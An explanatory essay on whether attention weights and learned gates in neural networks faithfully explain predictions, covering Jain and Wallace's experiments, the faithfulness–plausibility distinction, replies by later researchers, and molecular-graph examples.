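# Whether attention weights and learned gates explain which inputs matter to a neural network

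## Attention weights, gates and what it means to explain a prediction

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a molecule, into a prediction through a long series of multiplications and additions, using coefficients fitted to examples during training. Many networks also compute a new set of numbers for each input and multiply parts of the input by them. Attention weights and gates are both numbers of this kind. Attention weights are never negative and sum to one across the parts of the input. Gates usually lie between 0 and 1, and their sum is not fixed.

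Each of these numbers belongs to one word, atom or chemical bond, so people often display them as a coloured map over the input and take the map to show what the prediction depends on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, disputed that reading for models of text, and others soon disputed their argument. To follow the debate, one needs to know how the numbers enter the computation, what other ways there are to measure whether an input matters, and what an explanation has to get right.

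### Attention and gates in formulas

Take a model that classifies sentences. An encoder first turns each word into a vector, a list of *m* numbers. In most of the models that Jain and Wallace studied, the encoder is a recurrent network that runs over the sentence in both directions, so the vector for one word also carries traces of the words around it. Attention then takes three steps. A similarity function compares each word's vector $h_t$ with a query vector $q$ (for instance, the encoded form of a question about the text) and gives a score $s_t$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to one. The network adds up the vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

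$$s_t = \frac{h_t \cdot q}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

A final layer computes the prediction from the sum $c$. The score here is the scaled dot product, but a small learned network can replace it without changing the other two steps.

A sigmoidal gate starts from a score too, but it passes each score through the sigmoid function separately:

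$$g_t = \sigma(s_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_t}}$$

LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, use learned gates to set how much of an old state to carry forward, often with a separate gate for each component of the state vector.

Suppose that three inputs A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number. An input's contribution to the sum is its weight or gate times its vector.

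| Input | Score | Vector | Attention weight | Contribution | Gate | Gated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2.19 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Sum | | | 1.00 | 1.22 | 2.11 | 2.07 |

A has the largest attention weight and the largest gate, but B contributes more under both attention and gating because its vector is longer. The weights and gates also respond differently to changes in the scores. If every score rises by 3, the attention weights stay the same, while the gates rise to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. If only A's score rises, the attention weights of B and C fall because the weights must sum to 1, while their gates stay the same.

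### Message passing

Graphs need one more piece of machinery. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and a molecule makes a natural one, with atoms for nodes and bonds for edges. Most networks for graphs work by message passing, which Buterez, Janet and colleagues (2025), in *An end-to-end attention-based approach for learning on graphs*, describe as a repeated pair of operations: a message function gathers information from a node's neighbours, and an update function works it into the node's own vector. El-Masry, Monem and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered IC50 prediction for p53 inhibitors drug-target interaction*, give a common form of one round:

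$$h_v^{(k)} = f\Big( W_k \, \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)} + B_k \, h_v^{(k-1)} \Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node *v* after round *k*, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W_k$ and $B_k$ are learned matrices, and *f* is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each round averages the neighbours' vectors, transforms the average, adds a transformed copy of the node's own previous vector, and applies *f* to the result. After three rounds, a node's vector holds information from nodes up to three edges away.

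A gate on each edge changes one term:

$$h_v^{(k)} = f\Big( W_k \, \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} g_{uv}^{(k)} \, h_u^{(k-1)} + B_k \, h_v^{(k-1)} \Big), \qquad g_{uv}^{(k)} = \sigma\big(a_k \cdot [h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}]\big)$$

The square brackets join the two nodes' vectors end to end, and $a_k$ is a learned vector that turns the pair into a score. If A, B and C are the three neighbours of an atom, the plain average of their vectors is 0.67 and the gated average is 0.69. The gates are far from equal, but they reduce the two positive messages combined by about as much as they reduce the negative one. A graph attention network instead applies softmax to the scores of a node's neighbours, so the weights on its incoming edges sum to one and there is no need to divide by $|N(v)|$.

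### What a heatmap of weights claims

Jain and Wallace quote Li et al. (2016) to illustrate a view then common among natural language processing researchers: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) describes the interpretation behind this view, that a larger weight marks a more critical input, and calls that interpretation ill-defined. A reader can use an attention map to find words worth examining, but learns little about how the network got from those words to its output.

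Researchers who model molecules also use attention weights to explain predictions. El-Masry and colleagues predict the IC50, the drug concentration that halves a biological activity, for compounds that act on the pathway of the tumour-suppressing protein p53. They extract each bond's attention weight from the trained network, rescale the weights to run from 0 to 1, and draw the molecule with its bonds coloured from dark blue to yellow. They interpret yellow bonds as more informative for predicting the IC50. They report no test of whether deleting a yellow bond changes the predicted IC50.

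Buterez and colleagues write that explainability is one aspect where attention models excel, and they test a specific expectation on a network that treats the edges of a graph as its inputs. The energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital can depend on a small region, while the internal energy should spread over all the atoms. The attention scores should therefore be concentrated when the network predicts the first property and spread out when it predicts the second, and in the later layers they are. The bonds with the highest scores also tended to lie where the computed orbitals lie. This is better evidence than one coloured molecule, because the expectation could have failed. But both checks compare the weights with chemistry, so they would not detect a network that puts large weights on the right bonds and still gives almost the same energy without them.

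Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the boldest wording of the three. In *HYG-mol*, they present a heatmap of atoms as highlighting what predominantly drives the model's predictions. Their network groups atoms into substructures, such as rings and functional groups, and learns an attention weight for each atom in each group. They average these weights to score each group, then pass the group scores back to the atoms. They compare the result with the output of software that marks pharmacophores, the features through which a drug binds its target, and find a fair match on four molecules. In dexamfetamine, for example, the amine group scores 0.900 and the benzene ring 0.650.

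In Ma and colleagues' printed formulas, the softmax makes the weights within a group sum to one, so their average is one divided by the number of atoms, whatever the network has learned. A six-atom ring gets 1/6 and a two-atom group gets 1/2, both before and after training, which the paper does not mention. The published scores must therefore differ because of group size, the later step that adds up overlapping groups, or code that departs from the printed formulas. A match with four pharmacophore maps cannot show which of these explains the differences.

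### Measuring importance by other means

An attribution is a score for how much a prediction depends on a given input (a word, feature, node or edge). People who explain a prediction with a heatmap of attention weights are using the weights as attributions. Checking the weights requires attributions from another source, for which researchers mostly use three measures.

The input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to an input, measures how fast the prediction would change if the input changed by a tiny amount. In a network with attention, part of that change would come through the attention weights, since they also depend on the input. Jain and Wallace exclude this part, so their gradients measure the effect of each word with the attention weights held fixed.

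Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, removes one input to a trained model, without retraining it, and records how much the output changes. For a classifier, Jain and Wallace measure this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If the probabilities of two classes go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3.

These measures can disagree even on the three inputs in the table. Suppose the prediction is the attention-weighted sum, 1.22. With the weights held fixed, the gradient for each input is its attention weight, so A comes first. If we instead remove one input at a time and let softmax redistribute the weight between the other two, the sum becomes 1.66 without A, 0.64 without B and 1.54 without C. The changes are 0.44, 0.58 and 0.32, so B comes first. Both rankings are correct, because changing an input slightly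 and removing it are different interventions. Occlusion may also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence with a word missing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) counts such inputs among the things that can distort an evaluation. In a graph, there is also more than one way to remove an edge.

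Retrained ablation avoids testing a model on incomplete inputs that it was never trained to handle. The experimenter removes an input, trains the model again from scratch, and measures how much accuracy drops. A well-known version for feature attributions is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). As Shanklin and colleagues point out, this procedure changes the model, so the result describes a different model from the one whose prediction needed explaining. Suppose a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a trained network uses only the Celsius column. Occluding that column would ruin the network's prediction, but retraining without it would not reduce accuracy, because the new network would learn to use the Fahrenheit column.

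Ma and colleagues report this sort of ablation alongside their heatmaps, removing whole groups of features. Their accuracy score is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When predicting which compounds cross from the blood into the brain, the full model scores 91.7. The score falls to 85.7 without the features from a chemical language model, and to 88.1 without the standard physical and chemical descriptors. On a dataset of enzyme inhibitors, where the full model scores 85.4, removing the descriptors lowers the score more (to 79.9) than removing the language-model features (to 82.0). These results show how much accuracy across many molecules depends on each group of features, but they don't rank the atoms in any one molecule.

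### Faithful and plausible explanations

The vocabulary for judging a heatmap comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. One of the paper's examples is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes reasons for another model's decisions. The reasons will sound right because the generator was trained to produce convincing text, but nothing ties them to the other model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think such an explanation may be the worst kind in legal settings, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached reasons show how the model reached it.

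They also imagine a heatmap that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust the wrong predictions, but every map would misrepresent how the model works. They therefore hold that neither user performance nor human judgement of quality can measure faithfulness, since anyone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also hold that attention needs testing even though it is part of the network, because the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same tests as any other.

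An example from chemistry seems to show one of the two properties without the other. In *What Molecular Structure Cannot Tell Us*, Dietrich (2026) trained a message-passing network on public toxicity tests and ran aspirin through it. One test concerns the membrane potential of mitochondria, which aspirin's carboxyl group can disturb by carrying protons across the membrane. After three rounds of message passing, the network combines the vectors of the 13 atoms using softmax weights. (Dietrich calls this part a "gate network", but the weights sum to one, so they are attention weights in the sense used here.) Two carboxyl atoms together get 0.62 of the total weight, about four times an equal share, as a chemist would hope.

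Dietrich then applied GNNExplainer, which searches for the atoms with the most influence on a prediction. On average, it gave the carboxyl atoms 0.805 times as much importance as the rest of the molecule, and it highlighted the ring instead. In Dietrich's account, message passing had already added information about the ring to the carboxyl atoms' vectors, so a large weight on one of those vectors was partly a weight on the ring. The evidence is slight because it comes from one molecule, a network trained on a subset of 500, and a second attribution method that could itself be wrong. If this account holds, the attention map is plausible but unfaithful, and the GNNExplainer map is more faithful even though a chemist would reject it.

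The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, heatmaps rely on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They do not endorse this assumption, and independence fails in phrases such as "not bad", where each word's effect depends on the other.

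Proxies can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which tests whether the prediction holds when only the highlighted words are kept, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether it collapses when they are deleted. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word would be enough to make it negative, then highlighting only "awful" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because "dreadful" remains. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which measure to choose, and that the choice has to be justified by how the explanation will be used. Jacovi and Goldberg had already given up on a yes-or-no verdict, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere.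 They call instead for tests of whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

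## Jain and Wallace's argument that attention weights are not explanations

Jain and Wallace begin with what would have to be true of attention weights if a map of them were a faithful explanation. They expect two things:

1. The weights should correlate with other measures of how much each input matters, such as gradients.
2. Different weights should lead to correspondingly different predictions. If they don't, a map of the different weights is as plausible an explanation as a map of the learned ones.

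They find that neither condition holds consistently in recurrent networks with standard attention, and they conclude that the weights don't explain the predictions. This conclusion follows if a faithful explanation must meet both conditions, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute the experiments or deny that both conditions are necessary.

Jain and Wallace state their conclusion more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion. In the abstract, they write that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations", but in the discussion they call the modules' ability to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with an encoder complex enough to mix the words together. The milder wording fits the experiments better, because attention worked much better as an explanation with a simple encoder.

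### Models and datasets

Seven of the datasets are for classifying texts into two classes. The networks predict whether a sentence (in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) or a whole review (in IMDB) is positive about a movie, whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction, whether a newsgroup post is about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), and whether a news story is business or world news (AG News). The other two tasks use hospital discharge summaries. In one, the networks predict whether the patient has a diagnostic code for diabetes, and in the other, whether the patient's anemia is chronic or acute.

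For question answering, Jain and Wallace use CNN articles, where the network fills in a missing name, and three bAbI tasks, which pair very simple stories with questions that require one, two or three supporting facts. For inference, they use SNLI, where the network predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Average text length ranges from 8 words in the easiest bAbI task to 2,188 in the anemia summaries.

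They train three kinds of encoder on these tasks. The main one is a BiLSTM, the recurrent network introduced earlier, in which the vector for each word (its hidden state) also reflects the other words. The second, an averaging encoder, transforms each word's vector separately, so each hidden state depends on only one word. The third, a convolutional encoder, falls between these two because it combines words only within windows of up to seven. The averaging and convolutional encoders classify texts about as well as the BiLSTM but are markedly worse at answering questions.

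### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

For every text in the test sets, Jain and Wallace compute the gradient of the output with respect to each word and take its absolute value. They hold the attention weights fixed to measure how much a small change to a word would affect the output if its weight stayed as shown in the heatmap. When they instead remove one word at a time (leave-one-out), the hidden states and attention weights of the remaining words change too.

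They then compare the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out, using Kendall's τ. This measure takes every pair of words and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the earlier example, attention ranked the inputs A, B, C, and leave-one-out ranked them B, A, C. Two of the three pairs are in the same order, so τ is 1/3. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.10 means they agree on 55%, compared with the 50% expected from random order.

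The table gives the mean τ between attention and each measure. A range covers the means for the different classes.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
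| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one / two / three facts | 0.23 / 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.23 / 0.11 / 0.31 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

With a BiLSTM, every mean correlation between the attention and gradient rankings is positive but below 0.5, and on 20 Newsgroups the two rankings are barely related. On SST the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across texts, so attention and gradients agree well on some sentences and hardly at all on others. The correlation is statistically significant for every anemia summary, but only because the summaries are two thousand words long, which makes even a weak correlation easy to distinguish from zero.

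Jain and Wallace admit that any threshold for how high τ must be to trust attention weights is subjective, so they rely on comparisons. On average, τ between gradients and leave-one-out is about 0.25 higher than τ between attention and gradients, and more than 0.2 higher than τ between attention and leave-one-out, though SNLI is an exception to the second comparison. Attention also agrees with both measures far better in the averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM. The averaging encoder's τ against gradients is 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification tasks, and its τ against leave-one-out is about 0.375 higher on average than the BiLSTM's. Its high τ values on bAbI and CNN count for less, since it answers those questions poorly.

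The comparisons also address an objection that Jain and Wallace raise themselves. Most words in a long text hardly matter, so their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary, but Kendall's τ counts pairs of these words as much as pairs that involve important words. This noise could make τ low even if attention picked out the right few words. But it should then also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and the agreement in networks with an averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace still concede that attention might agree closely with the other measures on the top few words only.

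Later results suggest this concession was needed. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) call τ misleading because of noise among the low-ranked words. They use Pearson correlation instead, which compares the sizes of the scores rather than their ranks and so depends more on the largest ones. On 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace found a τ of about 0.1, they find a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between attention and gradients in an ordinary LSTM. Their LSTM runs in one direction only, so the change of measure may not account for the whole difference. On other tasks the Pearson correlation is also low, at 0.19 for detecting paraphrases and 0.16 for the two-fact bAbI questions. So attention and gradients do disagree on some tasks, but we can't tell from the τ values alone whether they disagree about important words.

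### Shuffling the weights

The expectation that different weights should change the prediction needs a different kind of experiment. Jain and Wallace run the network as usual, keep its hidden states, replace the attention weights and compute the output again. In the permutation test they replace the weights as follows:

1. Reassign the learned weights to the words at random.
2. Compute the new output from the same hidden states.
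3. Record the total variation distance between the new output and the original one.
4. Repeat for 100 shuffles and take the median distance.

Shuffling the learned weights can't change the prediction much if they are all nearly equal, so the informative texts are those where one word has a large weight. A reader of the heatmap would take that word to be the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace find many such texts where the median change in the prediction after shuffling is small.

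In one example, a negative movie review, the network puts heavy weight on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". The network's output is 0.01, close to the extreme for a negative review. Shuffling the attention weights changes the output by a median of only 0.006, and τ between the attention weights and the gradients is 0.29. These results count against concluding from the heavy weight that "waste" was largely responsible for the output.

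A small example helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that a text has three hidden states, and consider the logit, the score that the final layer passes through a sigmoid to get a probability. If all the weight were on the first state, the logit would be 2. It would also be 2 with all the weight on the second state, and it would be −1 with all the weight on the third. For any other weights, the logit is the weighted average of these three values. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is

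$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7$$

which gives a probability of 0.85. A shuffle is equally likely to put the 0.8 on any of the three states. On the first or second, the logit is 1.7 and nothing changes. On the third, the logit becomes −0.4, the probability drops to 0.40 and the predicted class flips. Since about two-thirds of the shuffles have no effect, the median change over 100 of them will almost certainly be zero. A small median therefore establishes that at least half of the possible reassignments barely matter, while the others may matter a great deal.

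The diabetes task is the main exception to Jain and Wallace's findings. For summaries that the network classifies as diabetic, shuffling the attention weights changes the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes and that the predicted probability falls when those words lose their weight. Yet Kendall's τ between attention and gradients is lower for the diabetic class (0.38) than for the other (0.47). Kendall's τ counts all pairs of words, and these summaries average nearly 1,900 words, so a few decisive words have almost no effect on it. It can therefore be low even when the weights clearly matter to the prediction.

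### Searching for adversarial weights

Random shuffles are a blunt instrument, so Jain and Wallace also search deliberately for weights that look as different as possible from the learned ones and leave the prediction almost unchanged. They call these adversarial weights. The search needs a measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}[\alpha, \alpha'] = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \alpha_t \ln \frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \alpha'_t \ln \frac{\alpha'_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \alpha'_t}{2}$$

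The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is zero when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no word has weight in both. This maximum does not depend on the length of the text.

For each text, the search looks for *k* sets of weights at once, and it solves this problem:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

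$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat{y}(\alpha^{(i)}), \hat{y}(\alpha)] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here α stands for the learned weights, $\hat{y}(\alpha)$ for the output they give, and TVD for total variation distance. The first sum rewards distance from the learned weights, and the second rewards variety among the adversarial ones. The tolerance ε is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has a larger tolerance because its output spreads over many possible answers and small changes to each can add up.

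In practice, Jain and Wallace replace the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it and adjust the weights with a standard optimizer. (They print the penalty with a plus sign, but it should presumably be a minus, since a plus would reward violations in a maximization.) They then discard any set of weights that changes the output by more than ε and record the largest divergence among the rest.

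In the three-state example, the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give a logit of 1.7, the same as the original weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The divergence between the two sets is about 0.31. The search could also reach (0, 0.9, 0.1), which gives the same logit and has a divergence of 0.46 from the original. A heatmap of either alternative would highlight the second state as the reason for the prediction, while a heatmap of the original weights would highlight the first.

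On the real datasets, the recorded divergence is often close to the maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace find only a weak tendency for the search to fail when the network concentrates its weight on a single word. Every dataset has texts where one word has a high weight and a very different set of weights gives the same prediction. For the movie review, the search moves the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output is still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. The diabetes task is again an exception, because the search finds only fairly similar weights for the diabetic class but very different ones for the other class.

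Some alternative weights that give the same prediction must exist. The weights for a text of *T* words have *T* − 1 degrees of freedom, because they must sum to one, and fixing the logit removes one more. For an average IMDB review of 179 words, the weights can therefore change in 177 independent directions without affecting the prediction. The experiment also shows that the alternatives are often very far from the learned weights.

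A fixed tolerance also makes the search easier when the network is confident. In the movie review, an output of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6. The tolerance allows the output to rise to 0.02, which raises the logit by 0.7, or to fall toward 0, which lowers the logit without limit. At an output of 0.5, the same tolerance would allow the logit to move by only 0.04 in either direction. Some of the alternative weights may therefore change the logit considerably while hardly affecting the final probability.

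Another of the paper's examples, which Chaszczewicz uses to illustrate the whole argument, is weaker than it looks because both sentences in its story name the same place. The story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The learned weights emphasize "garden" in Sandra's sentence and the adversarial weights emphasize it in John's, but the output changes by only 0.003. A network that answered with the word it weighted most would give "garden" in both cases, so the stable output isn't evidence against attention as an explanation of how this network picks its answer. A story in which John went to the kitchen would be a better test.

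A recent survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), summarizes the result as a failure of uniqueness, meaning that a model's output doesn't determine its attention weights. This is a narrower claim than that the weights explain nothing, as the three-state example shows. Suppose we delete one state at a time and let softmax redistribute its weight, with the other states unchanged. The logit changes by 1.2 when we delete the first state, by 0.03 when we delete the second and by 0.3 when we delete the third. Leave-one-out thus confirms that, under the learned weights, the prediction depends most on the first state, even though very different weights would give the same prediction. A network can therefore largely satisfy one of Jain and Wallace's two criteria for an explanation, agreement with measures such as leave-one-out, while failing the other, uniqueness.

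Jain and Wallace consider that adversarial weights might reveal a second explanation that is also correct. An attention map might highlight enough inputs to support the prediction without highlighting every input that supports it. They think a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations, but they accept that someone else might be satisfied with a sufficient one. By their standard, the weights in the three-state example should be split between the first two states.

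### Why recurrent encoders do worse

Jain and Wallace attribute the problem to the encoder. The network computes attention weights for hidden states, and in a BiLSTM each hidden state may depend on every word in the text. But a heatmap displays each hidden state's weight as if it belonged only to the word at that position.

The gradients make the difference concrete. Let *z* be the logit, $x_t$ the input for word *t*, and θ the vector of coefficients in the final layer. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient for word *t* is

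$$\text{averaging encoder:} \quad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \qquad\qquad \text{BiLSTM:} \quad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

With the averaging encoder, a word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient, so the two agree partly by construction. With the BiLSTM, word *t* affects the logit through every hidden state, but its own weight appears in only one term of the sum. If most of its influence passes through other positions, its weight is a poor measure of its importance. This is consistent with the gap between the encoders in the table, but the encoders also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing information across positions causes the gap.

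Mohankumar and colleagues directly tested a closely related idea, that if all the hidden states of a text are similar, any set of weights will produce nearly the same weighted sum. In the extreme case where each of three states alone would give a logit of 1.7, every set of weights gives 1.7. They measured similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all, which is 1 when the states all point in the same direction. In ordinary LSTMs they found conicities of 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors in the same space.

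They then trained LSTMs with an extra penalty on conicity, which lowered conicity by 71% to 93%. Accuracy stayed within about 8% of the original on every dataset. Shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the output of several ordinary LSTMs, but it substantially changed the output of the networks with more varied states. The correlation between attention and gradients also rose on every dataset except SNLI, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The experiment changes the similarity of the states but keeps the rest of the architecture the same, so it is better evidence about the cause than the comparison between encoders. It supports the view that shuffling has so little effect largely because the hidden states are similar.

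However, hidden states can be similar without each one mixing information from many words. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the states are similar because each one summarizes the whole text, and they cite the distribution of attention as evidence. On Yelp reviews, punctuation marks are 11% of the tokens but get 28.6% of the attention in an ordinary LSTM. With the penalty on conicity, their share of the attention drops to 3.1%. A full stop carries almost no information about whether a reviewer liked a restaurant, but the hidden state at a full stop may contain a summary of the sentence before it. If so, a large weight there is reasonable, but it misleads anyone who reads the heatmap as showing which words matter.

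### Limits that Jain and Wallace concede

Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the true measure of an input's importance. Both are clearly defined but can be hard to interpret in a non-linear network. They claim that poor agreement between attention and several such measures should worry anyone who relies on attention maps. This disagreement is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that attention is the measure at fault.

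Jain and Wallace also tested a limited range of models. They concentrated on recurrent encoders and tried two similarity functions, which gave comparable results. They left out architectures in which two texts attend to each other, and networks that produce text, such as translation systems. They think other encoders without recurrence, including convolutional ones, may behave as well as the averaging encoder if carefully designed.

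Much of the later debate had a similarly limited scope. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that most of the earlier studies used encoder models for classification. It instead studies language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters that generate text one token at a time. Its experiments test whether redistributing 16% to 24% of the attention changes the model's behavior in the predicted direction.

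Jain and Wallace's most important concession is that the attention module's learned parameters might make the adversarial weights unlikely. The search sets these weights directly, without checking whether the module could produce them. In the three-state example, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) gives the right logit, but a real network would have to compute a higher score for the second state than for the first, using the same parameters that it applies to every other text. Finding suitable weights for one text at a time doesn't show that any single trained network would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised this objection in their reply later in 2019.

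## Objections to the argument and the tests that followed

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reject Jain and Wallace's experiments with adversarial weights but call the correlation experiments convincing. They first published their objections as a blog post. Jain and Wallace revised their paper to address some of these objections, and *Attention is not not Explanation* criticizes the revised version. Other researchers questioned the correlations, and two more groups published their own tests in 2019.

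### Gradients and leave-one-out as a standard

Poor agreement between attention weights and another measure of input importance is evidence against attention only if that measure is nearly right. Chaszczewicz reports this objection from Neely and colleagues (2021), who compared a range of attribution methods and found little correlation among them. If most methods disagree with each other, a low correlation doesn't show that attention is the faulty one.

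Jain and Wallace reply that gradients and leave-one-out generally agree better with each other than with attention. But both methods measure the effect of changing a word before the encoder reads it, while an attention weight applies to a hidden state that already mixes many words. The two methods may therefore agree because both are based on changes to the input words, and a fairer test of attention would remove hidden states instead of words.

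### Removing hidden states

Serrano and Smith (2019) ran that test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They set chosen attention weights in a trained network to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recomputed the output from the same hidden states. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink in a way that never occurred during training. They regard this test as the lowest standard that attention should meet, since the test ignores everything the encoder did beforehand.

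Serrano and Smith tested networks that sort Yahoo questions into ten topics or predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some of the networks attend over all the words of a text at once. Others attend over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences, and for these they tested only the sentence weights. They used three versions of each design, one with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder that combines each input with at most two neighbors on either side, and one with no encoder.

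They first compared the effect of removing the highest weight with that of removing a random one. The highest weight nearly always had the larger effect on the output, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close. This favors attention, but the two effects were often almost equal even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the networks with recurrent encoders and sentence weights, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, although these networks typically attend over ten sentences or fewer. In just 8% to 12% of texts, removing the top sentence changed the class but removing a random one did not.

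Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is part of the reason. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough for the prediction. The sentence with the highest attention weight may then be a real reason for the prediction, even though removing it doesn't change the prediction.

To avoid this problem, they removed hidden states one after another until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking of importance, this should take few removals. They compared four orders: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of that gradient and the weight.

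The three inputs A, B and C from the first section show how the orders can differ. Their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their vectors are 1, 3 and −2. If the network answers "yes" when the weighted sum is above 1, its answer here is "yes", because the sum is 1.22. In the attention order, A is removed first, which raises the sum to 1.66, and the answer changes only after B is also removed. The gradient order starts with B, because the derivative of the sum with respect to each weight is the vector it multiplies, and B has the largest vector. The product order also starts with B, because B makes the largest contribution to the sum. Removing B alone lowers the sum to 0.64 and changes the answer.

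In Serrano and Smith's experiments, the attention order often changed the decision sooner than the random order, but the gradient order usually did better. In 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Finding a smaller set of hidden states whose removal changes the decision is enough to show that the attention order missed that set, and Serrano and Smith don't claim that gradients give the true ranking.

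Part of this advantage comes from the sign of the gradient. An attention weight is never negative, so an input that is strong evidence against the winning class can have a large weight, and removing it will never flip the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that "important" could also describe whatever pushes the output toward any class, and attention might do better by that definition. Yu and Ha (2026) similarly argue in *Warranted Attention* that whether a heavily weighted item helps a prediction depends on its vector's direction, the other items and the layers that follow.

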